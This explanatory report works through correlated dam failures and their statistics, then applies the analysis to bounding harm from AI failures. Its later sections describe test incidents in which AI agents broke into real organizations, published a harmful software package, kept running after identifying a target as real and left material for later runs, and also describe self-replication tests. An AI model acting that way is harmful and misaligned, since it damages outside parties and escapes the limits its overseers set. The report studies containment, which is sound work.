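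Banqiao is by far the deadliest dam failure in the worldwide record. Rana and colleagues put the deaths from all large reservoir failures between 1965 and 2020 at about 40,100. The University of Waterloo summary doesn't give the toll they used for Banqiao, but it must be lower than the widely quoted high estimates of roughly 170,000 to 240,000, which include later deaths from disease and hunger. A common low estimate of about 26,000, which counts only people who drowned, would fit. We can use a toll of 220,000 to test how much the average depends on the estimate chosen for Banqiao.

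Assuming that the 40,100 includes 26,000 for Banqiao, the results are:

| Toll used for Banqiao | Total deaths | Deaths per failure | Banqiao's share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 14,100 | 23–36 | – |
| 26,000 | 40,100 | 66–102 | 65% |
| 220,000 | 234,100 | 385–594 | 94% |

The ranges come from dividing deaths by 608 and by 394 failures (one fewer in each case without Banqiao). The university's summary gives 64 to 98 deaths per failure, slightly less than its totals imply. If Rana and colleagues used a different death toll for Banqiao, the high case could be anywhere from about 360 to 660.

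One disaster therefore changes the average by a factor of about 17, even in a record with hundreds of failures. That disaster involved more than one failure, since other dams broke in the same storm and the death tolls usually include them. An analyst who calculated the average in July 1975 would have had no indication that it would change so much the next month.

A dam's size also doesn't show where the next such disaster will be. Two dams above Derna in Libya broke in September 2023 after 414 millimetres of rain in a day. Nearly 6,000 people died, according to Wodne Sprawy's *New dams pose increased risk of failure. Scientists call for investment*. Both dams were small, and IHE Delft's *Dams at increasing danger of collapse due to climate change and conflict* notes that 73% of the world's dams are larger. Teton Dam was 93 metres high, but its failure killed 11 people.

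### New dams and the forecast to 2035

The yearly failure rate for all dams can fall while new dams become more dangerous, because most dams are old and have survived their early years. ICOLD's figures suggest this may be happening. Of the 11,105 dams built between 1976 and 2000, 32 (0.29%) have failed, compared with 10 (0.38%) of the 2,641 built since. The newer dams have had less time to fail, so it is fairer to compare failures within the first five years. About 19 of the older dams failed that early, as did all 10 of the newer dams that failed, so the early failure rate more than doubled, from 0.17% to 0.38%.

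Ten failures is a small number, and ICOLD suggests that the internet may simply have made failures easier to find. But all ten in ICOLD's appendix were in Brazil, India, Iraq, Laos, Pakistan and Vietnam, and none was in a rich country. This may be partly because poorer countries now build many of the new dams.

Antonio Moreno-Rodenas and colleagues used survival analysis to separate such effects in *Age, climate and economic disparities drive the current state of global dam safety* (2025). Survival analysis estimates the chance that a dam fails at each age, given that it has lasted until then, and lets that chance vary with other features, such as the dam's height and its country's income. It also includes dams that are still standing, since each has survived to its present age. The data came from ICOLD's register and failures since 1900.

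Down To Earth reported that the study found rising failure rates among new dams in low-income regions, especially in monsoon climates. According to Wodne Sprawy, earth dams were 2.31 times as likely to fail as concrete ones, and overtopping, in which water flows over the top of the dam, had become two to three times as frequent in the past two decades. The researchers link this mainly to a growing risk of floods. Wodne Sprawy says the risk of failure rises again after 50 years, whereas Down To Earth says signs of an ageing effect are less apparent than the danger in the first years.

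The analysis predicts 23 failures of large dams between 2023 and 2035, not counting dams not yet built. Since new dams are the riskiest, the total should be higher. It could be higher still if the analysis relied on ICOLD's failure list for China, because that list omits almost all Chinese failures while the register includes China's dams. The researchers also estimate that 4.4% of large dams, or about 2,700, have a yearly chance of failure above 1 in 10,000, the level that design guidelines aim for at dams whose failure would do great harm.

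### What the record can predict

A record like this is most useful for predicting how many dams in a large group will fail. If failures are independent, the actual number usually differs from the expected number by no more than about twice the square root of the expected number. If 23 failures are expected, the range is roughly 14 to 32. The forecast doesn't identify which dams will fail, and it is even less informative about how many people will die, because death tolls have a heavy tail.

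The prediction gets weaker as the group of dams gets smaller. Britain has had no fatal dam failure since 1925, but a 2013 review by the engineering firm Atkins attributed this to luck, according to *Concurrent risks of dam failure due to internal degradation, strong winds, snow* (2017). There had been many failures of small reservoirs and many other incidents. If the chance of a fatal failure somewhere in Britain were 1 in 31 every year, a run of 92 years without one would still happen about 5% of the time. So the clean record is good evidence against a yearly chance much above 3%, but it can't show that the chance is as low as one in a thousand.

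The same limit applies to the largest dams, where a failure could be worst. ICOLD counts 761 dams higher than 100 metres and lists one failure among them, at Vajont, where the dam itself stayed standing. If those dams have stood for 40 years on average, which is a guess, they have about 30,000 dam-years between them without a collapse. By the same reasoning as for Britain, that rules out only collapse rates above about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is barely enough to show that the highest dams meet the target in the guidelines.

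All these calculations assume that each failure is independent of the others. With 100 independent failures, the typical error in the estimated rate is about a tenth. If the 100 failures came from ten storms that each broke ten dams, there would be only about ten independent observations, and the error would be about a third. China's failures may be clustered like this, since 507 of them happened between 1959 and 1961 and another 554 around 1973.

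## Testing whether dams fail together

Dividing failures by dam-years gives an average rate, which can be the same for very different dangers. A country that loses one dam a year for a century has the same rate as one that loses a hundred in one night and none in the rest of the century. The two countries differ in the correlation of their failures, which measures how much more often dams fail together than they would if each failed independently.

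### How correlation changes the worst year

Take two dams that each have a probability p of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is p². The correlation is

ρ = (P − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where P is the actual chance that both fail. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the dams always fail together.

Even a very small correlation can matter. If each dam has a yearly failure probability of p = 0.0001 and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.01, the probability P that both fail in the same year is about one in a million, a hundred times what it would be if the failures were independent. When one dam fails, the other has about a 1% chance of failing in the same year, rather than 0.01%.

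In a large group these small chances add up. For N dams, with the same p for each and the same ρ for every pair, the average number of failures a year is Np and the variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent dams, and the part inside is the effect of all the pairs. With 10,000 dams and p = 0.0001, the average is one failure a year. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical spread around that average. It is about 1 if the dams are independent. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 10 without changing the average. In years when a given dam fails, about 100 others also fail on average. At most one year in a hundred can have 100 or more failures, because otherwise the average would be higher than one.

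Another way to express this is the effective number of independent units:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

In the example, the effective number is 99, so an insurer covering all 10,000 dams would have spread the risk no better than one covering 99 independent dams. Adding more dams would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

The correlation alone does not determine how bad the worst year can be. Suppose the 10,000 dams stand in 100 valleys, with 100 dams in each, and all the dams in a valley fail together or not at all. If the valleys are independent, the average correlation is about 0.01. Suppose instead that the dams usually fail one at a time, but each year has a one-in-a-million chance of an event that breaks them all. The correlation is again about 0.01 and the standard deviation about 10, but a single common cause can now destroy all 10,000 dams rather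 than 100. An engineer therefore also needs to know how many dams each common cause can destroy.

### Two worlds with the same average

The danger is easiest to see by comparing two imaginary worlds, each with 10,000 dams and an average of one failure a year. In one, the dams fail independently. In the other, the dams have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of all failing together, and otherwise none fail.

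| | Independent failures | All fail at once |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | about 1 | about 100 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |

A year with ten or more dam failures is about 900 times as likely in the second world, where every dam fails in such a year.

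Someone who watched the second world for 50 years would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no failures. They would probably conclude that the dams were safe, and safe dams would have produced the same record. If they knew that the average was one failure a year, they would be alarmed by even a decade without one, because independent dams with that average have only about a 1-in-22,000 chance of going that long without a failure. But people normally estimate the average from the record, which in this case contains no failures.

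Real dams also fail one at a time, which makes the risk of them all failing together harder to detect. Suppose the world where dams fail independently also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing all its dams at once. The true average is then about two failures a year. But a 50-year record would have a 99.5% chance of showing only the ordinary failures, about one a year, and so would miss half of the expected losses. A record would need to cover about 30,000 years to have a 95% chance of including even one year in which all the dams failed together.

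A record without a mass failure therefore cannot establish that dams, or copies of an AI model, fail independently. Testing for independence also requires looking for causes that could break many of them together. For dams, the main candidates are storms, upstream failures and shared design mistakes.

### Banqiao, a storm that broke 62 dams

In August 1975, the remains of Typhoon Nina stalled over Henan province, China. Banqiao, a large earth dam there, was designed for 306 millimetres of rain in a day, which engineers expected once in a thousand years. Near the centre of the storm, more than a metre fell in a day. At about 1 a.m. on 8 August, the reservoir rose 30 centimetres above the wall on top of the dam, and the dam collapsed. It was one of 62 dams in the province that failed in the disaster.

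Coincidence cannot explain this. If 1,000 dams failed independently at China's average rate, about one would fail each year, and the chance of 62 or more failing in the same year would be about 1 in 10⁸⁹.

The dams faced the same storm, and they also shared a weakness in design. China built over 100 dams in the Zhumadian area of Henan between 1957 and 1959, during the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of rushed industrialization. Officials wanted reservoirs to retain as much water as possible and gave little thought to letting floods through. Chen Xing, the chief engineer of the dam projects, objected and lost his post. When every dam in an area has too little room for floods, a storm that overwhelms one is likely to overwhelm many.

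The storm also disabled the measures that should have limited the damage. Floodwater knocked out the telephone exchange, so the control office lost contact with the rainfall stations upstream. Officials finally gave permission to open the dam, but the telegrams didn't reach its operators. Silt partly blocked the gates. Some towns downstream received an evacuation notice, but others across the river did not. An engineer who assumed that the dam, its gates and the warning system would fail independently would have badly underestimated the chance of losing all three.

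Once some dams had broken, their water threatened others. This is called a cascade, where one failure causes the next. When Banqiao failed, about 13,000 cubic metres of water per second were flowing into its reservoir, and the peak outflow was 78,800. A dam downstream could face a flood six times as large as the river's own. The nearby Shimantan Dam had also failed, and the authorities feared for the dam downstream of both at Suya Lake, which already held 1.2 billion cubic metres. They bombed several other dams to divert water away from it. The usual count of 62 failed dams doesn't separate those broken by rain from those broken by water released upstream.

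Two dam failures in Michigan are a clearer example of a cascade. On 19 May 2020, after heavy rain, part of the Edenville Dam gave way, and the flood ran down the Tittabawassee River and over the top of the Sanford Dam, which failed too. Nobody died. A historical database would count these as two failures, though the first caused the second.

If each dam failure on a river has a chance c of breaking the next dam downstream, the chance that a failure at the top breaks the next k dams is c^k. With c = 0.5, it breaks the next five dams only 3% of the time. But c changes along the river. Each dam that breaks adds its reservoir to the flood, which makes the next failure more likely. A long, wide valley between two dams makes the next failure less likely because the flood wave weakens as it travels.

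### Why nobody agrees on Banqiao's death toll

Estimates of the death toll in Henan range from about 26,000 to 240,000. The highest includes 140,000 deaths from famine and disease among survivors, many of whom were trapped by the water for more than a week. Subtracting these leaves about 100,000 deaths from the flood itself. The provincial Communist Party committee gave a similar figure in August 1975, when it reported 85,600 deaths among people from Henan and no more than 100,000 in all.

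The lower figure of 26,000 appeared in the 1990s in an official history of Chinese floods, but accounts from individual communities suggest that it is too low. In Shahedian, which was just below the dam and had been warned, 827 of 6,000 people died. In the Wencheng commune, which had not been warned, half of the 36,000 people died. The flood also killed all 9,600 people in the Daowencheng commune. These deaths add up to about 28,400, more than the official total for the whole province, unless the counts for the two communes overlap.

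The government treated its documents on the disaster as a state secret until 2005, so outsiders could not check any of the numbers while memories were fresh. For comparing dams with other technologies, the exact death toll matters less than the fact that the deadliest event on record was a correlated failure of multiple dams. Describing it as one dam's failure misrepresents how dams cause mass death.

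### Liulan, July 2026

Typhoon Maysak caused a smaller version of the same event in Guangxi, in southern China. On the morning of 6 July 2026, the Liulan and Yunbiao reservoirs in the city of Hengzhou overflowed and breached, and a third reservoir, Liuwang, overflowed, according to China Daily's *Three reservoirs at risk, evacuations underway in Nanning, Guangxi* (2026). *广西横州六蓝水库坝体现缺口* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, quotes a notice from Hengzhou that named two more reservoirs in danger, Sancha and Chayuan. Officials blamed the typhoon's rain, so the storm appears to have caused both breaches, rather than one breach causing the other.

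Zhang's *China dam collapse* (2026) reported that two sections of the dam at Liulan gave way. More than 100,000 people lived downstream. The Turkish news agency Anadolu (2026) reported that 48,000 people had left the affected areas by the end of the day.

Global Times' *Guangxi death toll from Typhoon Maysak rises to 39* (2026) put the region's toll on 9 July at 39 dead and nine missing. The Liulan breach accounted for 26 of the dead and seven of the missing, though some of the missing might already have been counted among the dead because officials had not yet identified five of the bodies. The confirmed toll from the breach was still 26 on 24 July, according to Xinhua's *State Council establishes special team to investigate deadly south China reservoir breach* (2026).

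That team, under the Ministry of Emergency Management, is to establish the causes and who was responsible. *China turns to public for help in deadly dam collapse probe* (Liu, 2026) reports that the team was still gathering evidence at the end of July, when it asked the public to send information by 15 August. It had not announced any findings by then, so explanations of the collapse remain provisional.

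The most detailed explanation comes from Xie Zhijie, the head of the reservoir's service station, in an interview with the Chinese newspaper Southern Weekly. The article has since disappeared from the internet, but the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 summarized it in *廣西六藍水庫站長稱自潰壩無用、洩洪閘失靈 陸媒報導網上被刪* (2026). Xie said that the spillway gates failed, and so did a second safeguard called a fuse section. This was a lower-value stretch of embankment beside the main dam, meant to wash away if the lake got too high and so save the main dam, but it survived when the main dam broke. According to a 2009 design report, vehicles driving over the fuse section had packed its soil hard, which made it more resistant to water.

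Xie considered blowing up the fuse section, but the station had no explosives, more than 7,000 people lived below it, and he needed permission. The phone signal was failing that morning, and his 11 calls to the mayor didn't get through. At Banqiao 51 years earlier, officials had also lost communications and found they had no explosives to let the water out faster. This account of the station's failure is Xie's, and he has reason to defend his decisions, including not opening the gates fully overnight. But if it is right, the storm again caused the dam and its safeguards to fail together.

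Liulan and Yunbiao also date from the same period. Workers built Liulan between 1958 and 1960, by hand and largely without heavy machinery. They used one kind of soil and no concrete core, a cheap design that erodes quickly once water runs over the top. Yunbiao dates from the 1950s or 1960s, according to *廣西洪災39死｜南寧橫州「六藍水庫」潰堤下的公共追問*, an article from the Hong Kong news site HK01. The article quotes a vice-minister of water resources, who said in 2020 that about 80% of China's more than 98,000 reservoirs were built between the 1950s and the 1970s.

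After repairs, such dams can share a design standard as well as an age. The tender for strengthening Liulan in 2009 called for a dam that could handle a 100-year flood, one with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. If 1,000 reservoirs had that standard, on average about ten a year would face a larger flood. Because neighbouring reservoirs get the same storms, these floods would cluster, with none in many years and dozens in a few. Reservoirs usually have some safety margin above the design flood, so most of these floods would not cause a breach.

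A period without dam failures is hard to interpret, as the years before Liulan show. HK01 notes that in April 2025 China's water ministry announced the country's first three years in a row without a dam collapse, from 2022 to 2024. China had averaged about four failures a year between 2000 and 2016. If failures were independent and the rate had stayed the same, the chance of three years with none would be about 1 in 160,000. So probably the rate had fallen, failures come in clusters, or officials had missed or left out some small ones. We can't tell which from those three years alone, and only a real fall in the rate would be a reason to feel safer.

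### Dams that share a mistake

A shared design can also make dams fail for the same reason but at different times. The clearest test is St. Francis Dam in California, which collapsed in 1928, because another dam had nearly the same design. William Mulholland, the head of Los Angeles's water department, had recently built a curved concrete dam, now called Mulholland Dam, in the hills directly above Hollywood, and his engineers adapted its plans for St. Francis.

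Both were gravity dams, which hold back water by their weight. Water that seeps under such a dam pushes up on it, and this uplift reduces the friction that keeps the dam from sliding. The resistance from friction is

R = (W − U) · tan φ

where W is the dam's weight, U is the upward force of the water and φ is the friction angle, which depends on how rough the contact with the rock is. In a simple case, a dam with a triangular cross-section has a full lake on one side, no water on the other and no drains underneath. The pressure under its base falls steadily from one side to the other. U is then the weight of a triangle of water the same size as the dam. Concrete is about 2.4 times as dense as water, so uplift cancels about 42% of the dam's weight, and with it 42% of the friction.

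The builders of the St. Francis dam put drains under only its central part and raised it during construction without widening the base to match. Investigators in 1928 blamed the rock on the western side, which softened when wet. Decades later the engineer J. David Rogers argued that an ancient landslide on the eastern side had moved first and that uplift had made the dam less stable. On either account, the failure required both a weak design and bad ground.

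Mulholland Dam shared much of the design but stood on different ground. The city lowered the lake after the disaster, and in the 1930s workers piled a huge bank of earth against the downstream face to support the dam, which still stands. Its survival shows that after a flaw causes one disaster, people can have years to repair the other structures that share it. It doesn't prove that the shared design was harmless, particularly since the lowered lake no longer put the dam under full load.

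The failure of the Malpasset dam in southern France involved a mistake that the whole profession shared. Malpasset was a thin arch dam, 66 metres high, that carried the push of the water sideways into the valley's rock. Its designer, André Coyne, was one of the world's leading dam engineers and a former president of ICOLD. On 2 December 1959, after heavy rain had filled the lake almost to the top for the first time, the dam burst. The flood reached the town of Fréjus and killed 423 people, by the usual count.

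The concrete was sound. The accepted explanation is that the dam squeezed the rock on the left bank so hard that cracks closed and water could no longer drain through it. Water pressure built up behind this barrier and pushed out the wedge of rock between the barrier and a fault below, which left the arch without support. Engineers of the time routinely allowed for water pressure under heavy gravity dams but generally neglected it in the foundation rock of thin arch dams.

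This omission could have affected arch dams in many countries, including others that Coyne had designed. But only Malpasset burst that night, because its rock had an unusual combination of cracks and faults, and its lake had just filled. After the inquiry, engineers paid much more attention to water in rock foundations and drilled drains to relieve the pressure, at both existing and new dams.

The correlation formula shows why a shared mistake of this kind causes fewer simultaneous failures than a storm. Suppose engineers design all 10,000 dams with a rule that has an even chance of being wrong. If the rule is right, each dam has a yearly failure probability of 0.5 in 10,000, and if it is wrong, 1.5 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000. The shared uncertainty produces a correlation of only 0.000025 and raises the standard deviation of the yearly number of failures from about 1 to 1.12.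 A wrong rule triples the expected number of failures compared with a right one, which is serious, but the failures still happen one by one if each dam needs its own trigger. Engineers therefore have a chance to notice the mistake before it destroys many dams. They lose that chance when a storm triggers failures at many flawed dams at once, as in Henan.

### How far a common cause can reach

A cascade can reach only the dams downstream on the same river system. It ends at the sea or at a lake with enough spare room to hold the flood, as American Falls Reservoir had when Teton Dam failed. A large reservoir that is already full can make the flood worse by adding its own water, which is why the authorities were prepared to sacrifice smaller dams to save the one at Suya Lake.

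Storms cross from one river basin to another. Global Times' *Flood response upgrades to top level amid reservoir breach* (2026) reports that during Typhoon Maysak, water rose above warning level at 82 monitoring stations on 65 rivers in Guangxi. But officials around Nanning, the regional capital, named only five reservoirs in danger, two of which breached. Dams under the same storm differ in how much rain they get, how full they are beforehand and how much water their spillways can pass. The storm doesn't affect dams outside its area. The 62 dams that failed in 1975 would be less than 0.1% of the reservoirs China has today.

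A warming climate affects a much larger area than any storm, since it can make extreme floods more likely in many countries. But like a wrong design rule, it mainly raises the failure rate over decades. It would not make a dam in China and a dam in Brazil break on the same night, though it could make each storm break more of the dams in its path.

One generation of designs can be used for more dams than any one storm covers. China built 45,410 reservoirs between 1958 and 1965, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸國務院成立六藍水庫潰壩災害調查評估組*, nearly half as many as it now has in use. If they share weaknesses, geography doesn't limit how many are affected. They haven't failed together because soil, rock, maintenance and weather vary from place to place, so a shared weakness causes breaches at different times. How much this protects them depends on how people use the time between failures. Owners of other reservoirs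 could check whether traffic has hardened their own fuse sections, for instance, but only if they hear that this may have happened at Liulan, and taking the article offline made that less likely.

War is an exception to most of these limits, because an attacker can choose dams in different valleys and make each one fail. On the night of 16–17 May 1943, British bombers breached the Möhne and Eder dams in Germany, which stand in separate river basins, killing more than a thousand people. The number of aircraft and suitable bombs Britain had, rather than geography, limited the attack. If one computer system controlled the gates at many dams, an intruder or a faulty update could open them all without aircraft or bombs, although open gates normally release far less water than a breach.

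## Looking for a limit on what one AI failure can do

A dam holds the water that does the damage, so an engineer can work out the worst case by surveying the lake. An AI model holds only numbers and does harm through the things its output reaches, such as accounts, computers, machines and people, so any limit on the harm has to come from those things.

As a formula, the limit would be

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

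where n is the number of systems the AI can affect before somebody stops it, and each h is the most harm that anyone could do through one of those systems. If an agent can open the gates of one dam and do nothing else, the lake limits the AI failure just as it limits a dam failure. If the agent can open the gates of 50 dams, the limit is the total for the 50 lakes. The formula works only with a complete list of systems, much as the energy calculation for Vajont needed to include the landslide. It also assumes that the harms simply add up, which isn't true if one system is the backup for another.

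### What could keep the total down

The easiest limit to calculate is the one that people set through an agent's permissions. An agent that may refund customers up to $50 each, at most 200 times a day, can lose the company at most $10,000 a day. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the computer security rule of "least privilege", which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. They also recommend circuit breakers, which automatically halt a process when it crosses a set threshold. Stock markets added new circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. All of this depends on software that enforces the permissions, because telling an agent not to do something doesn't prevent it from doing it.

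An agent may be able to reach more systems than it has permission to use. Engineers can check this in advance by trying to connect to other systems from the agent's machine. If the machine has no network connection, the list of systems it can reach is short and the limit is fairly firm. The list for a machine on the open internet includes every connected computer with a flaw the agent could exploit, and nobody knows how many there are. One computer may also hold the passwords to others, so a count of direct connections can be too low.

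Computing power limits how much an agent can do. If a developer allows it 1,000 hours of computer time and each step takes ten seconds, the agent can take at most 360,000 steps. But limiting the number of steps does little to limit harm, since one step might correct a spelling mistake and another might delete a hospital's records. And if the agent gains access to other computers, it can take more than 360,000 steps.

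If a timer ends every run after, say, an hour, that is the longest an agent can run. But we can't calculate how long a failure will go unnoticed, because that depends on what people happen to be watching. Ending the run also doesn't remove anything the agent has already sent elsewhere.

Physical machinery and materials are the closest equivalent to the limited water in a reservoir. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to get. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that biological attacks also have bottlenecks, because an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill that written instructions don't provide. It is at least possible to estimate how much of these an attacker could obtain. Harming data, money or software requires no such materials.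 An AI agent might also cause physical harm without its own machinery, by reaching a control system already connected to a network or by persuading a person to do the work.

An operator can calculate a limit on what one AI failure can do from enforced permissions, tested connections, a fixed computing budget and a timer, as long as the agent stays within them. But the list of systems the agent can reach can grow during the failure, whereas the lake behind a failing dam gains only the water the river brings in.

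### A store that drains and a process that spreads

The water in a lake runs out as it does damage. In the simplest model, the flow is proportional to the amount that remains:

dS/dt = −k · S

S = S₀ · e^(−kt)

Here S is the amount left, S₀ is the amount at the start, t is the time and k sets how fast the store drains. The flow is greatest at the beginning, and the total release cannot exceed S₀. A real breach takes time to widen, so its flow peaks later, but the same limit applies.

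In a process that copies itself, every copy makes more copies. Growth is proportional to the number that already exist, until targets run short:

dI/dt = K · I · (1 − I/N)

I = N / (1 + (N/I₀ − 1) · e^(−Kt))

I is the number of infected computers, I₀ is the number at the start, N is the number that could be infected and K is the growth rate. While I is small, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and I doubles every 0.69/K seconds. As I approaches N, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops.

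To compare the two, take a store of 75,000 units that loses half of what remains every minute, and a computer worm that starts on one machine, doubles every 8.5 seconds and has 75,000 possible targets. That doubling time makes K 0.082 per second.

| Time | Units released from the store | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 37,500 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 56,250 | 14,400 |
| 3 minutes | 65,600 | 72,700 |
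| 4 minutes | 70,300 | 75,000 |

Both processes have the same upper limit, but the amount saved by stopping them falls differently over time. Stopping them after one minute saves half of the store and 99.8% of the computers. Stopping them after three minutes saves an eighth of the store but only 3% of the computers. A spreading failure is easy to contain at the beginning, if anyone notices it, but soon becomes almost impossible to contain.

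An observer also learns less from the early stages of a spreading process. After a minute, the store is half empty and its flow has visibly slowed. In the same minute, the worm has infected 133 computers, and at the same growth rate it would have infected 133 even with 75 million targets. So an observer could measure how fast the worm was growing but couldn't tell from the curve where it would stop.

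Another difference is that a flood gets its energy from its own lake, whereas a worm runs on the electricity and network connections of the computers it infects. The worm's limit therefore depends on its targets, and we could learn nothing about it by examining the first infected machine.

### Slammer, a worm that ran out of targets

The worm in the example grows at the rate measured for Slammer, which began to spread at about 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many owners hadn't installed it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers.

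The equation predicts that Slammer would infect 90% of its targets in 2 minutes and 45 seconds. The real worm passed 90% within ten minutes. It probably took longer than predicted because its copies competed for network capacity. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that each infected computer sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, at first about 4,000 a second on average. After about three minutes, the total levelled off at 55 million a second because many networks were full. That is an average of only about 730 a second for each of 75,000 computers.

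Congestion slowed the worm but protected few computers from it. Many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable computer.

With the right measurements, someone could have estimated Slammer's ceiling during its first minute. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a copy sent to a random one had N chances in 4.3 billion of finding a vulnerable computer. If each infected computer sends s copies a second, the growth rate is

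K = s · N / 4.3 billion

With K at 0.082 and s at 4,000, N is about 88,000. The one-second uncertainty in the doubling time alone means N could be anywhere from 78,000 to 99,000. The estimate agrees well with the count by Moore and colleagues, who recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true number was higher. In principle, someone could have estimated N before the worm existed by surveying the internet for the same flaw.

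That estimate would have applied to one flaw. An earlier worm, Code Red, used a different flaw and infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001, though the number of infections took about 37 minutes to double. Nobody could have predicted the harm from even a perfect count of vulnerable computers. Slammer contained no code designed to damage anything, but its traffic led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble with data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. If the worm had also erased data, the same number of infections would have done far more harm.

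An AI model would take much longer to copy than Slammer, which fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, the file would be about 2.5 billion times as large, and sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take 22 hours. The computer receiving it would also have to be powerful enough to run it. For a model that copies itself, N is the number of such computers it can break into or rent, which is far smaller than the number of computers on the internet. Smaller models can run on ordinary machines, though they are usually less capable. But a model could also cause a spreading failure by writing a small program that copies itself, and that program would face none of these limits.

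The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured some of the skills a model would need to copy itself. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI said that two models had succeeded in more than 60% of its simplified tests of self-replication, but it thought an attempt in real-world conditions would be unlikely to succeed. One reason for caution about such scores is that copying takes several steps. If it took five, each with a 60% chance of success, the whole attempt would have only an 8% chance. Two tries at each step would raise that to 42%, so a safety margin that depends on an agent making mistakes can shrink quickly if the agent can try again.

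### What the test incidents of July 2026 reached

On 30 July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs after its competitor OpenAI reported that OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Six of Anthropic's runs had reached real organizations. In each of the six, Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the tests.

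AISI found its own incident two days before Anthropic's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

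| Test | What the agents reached | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Login credentials at one company and a database with several hundred rows of real data | No intervention reported; none of the runs stopped when the model's reasoning identified the company as real |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5, one run | A harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, then further systems at a security company | The public software registry's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour |
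| Anthropic: a research model, one run | Scans of about 9,000 targets and a break-in at one company | The model stopped after finding evidence that the target was real |
| AISI: two models, ten runs | 19 actions, including an attempt to get harmful code into a public software project | A human reviewer refused the code; AISI ended all runs within an hour of a security alert |

The AI models in Anthropic's tests could reach the whole internet, although they were supposed to reach only simulated systems. Nobody at Anthropic or the testing firm knew this until late July, though the earliest incident dated from April. Anyone calculating the worst case beforehand would have counted only the simulated systems and set an extremely low limit, which would have been badly wrong even with correct arithmetic.

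The number of systems an agent reached doesn't show how many it could have reached. For example, the 15 systems that ran the harmful package were those that installed it during the hour it was available. Mythos 5 hadn't targeted the security company, which ran the package because it routinely downloads new packages to check them for malware. A more popular package, or one available for longer, could have reached many more systems. Removing the package stopped only new installations, and by then the agent could already have had the security company's credentials.

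A run's effects also sometimes continued after it ended. One of AISI's agents left public messages, accounts and other material for agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. An operator who calculates a limit from the length of one run would leave out these later effects.

The outcomes were still mild. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its incident, and none of its agents tried to break out of the environment that isolated them from its other systems. Anthropic considers the database break-in the most serious of its cases. It says the filters and monitoring on its public models, which were absent in these tests, would have blocked the behaviour. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't yet say how likely they are elsewhere. Conditions matter a great deal, since agents took such actions in 8% of AISI's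 runs but reached real organizations in only 0.004% of Anthropic's, a difference of nearly 2,000 times.

### Whether a capable enough system has a limit

These agents did limited damage, but people disagree about whether a much more capable one would too. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the case for expecting no calculable limit. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which gives its author's views rather than the institute's, applies an oil company's methods to AI. A risk engineer begins with the worst credible outcome. In a refinery this could be an exploding reactor, but not a meteor strike, which would be too far-fetched. For advanced AI, the essay puts the worst credible outcome at human extinction. It argues that the usual methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI smarter than people, because engineers have neither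 decades of records nor a detailed model of cause and effect.

The essay contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the probability was above three in a million. The scientists understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk and conclude that they could go ahead, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI.

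This supports the claim that nobody can calculate a limit today, but a limit might still exist. The atmosphere was just as safe before anyone did the calculation. The conclusion that a capable enough AI would have no useful limit depends on a further premise, that it would find ways past every restriction, including ways its designers hadn't thought of. The essay's author accepts that developers should sharply restrict what an early system can do in the world while they study it, but doubts that this would reduce the risk by several factors of ten.

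Narayanan and Kapoor reject that premise. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing but think people can prevent even a very capable system from gaining dangerous power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, an AI that made itself far cleverer would still lack the password to a bank unless it could steal it or persuade someone to hand it over. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often greater capability would make such theft or persuasion possible.

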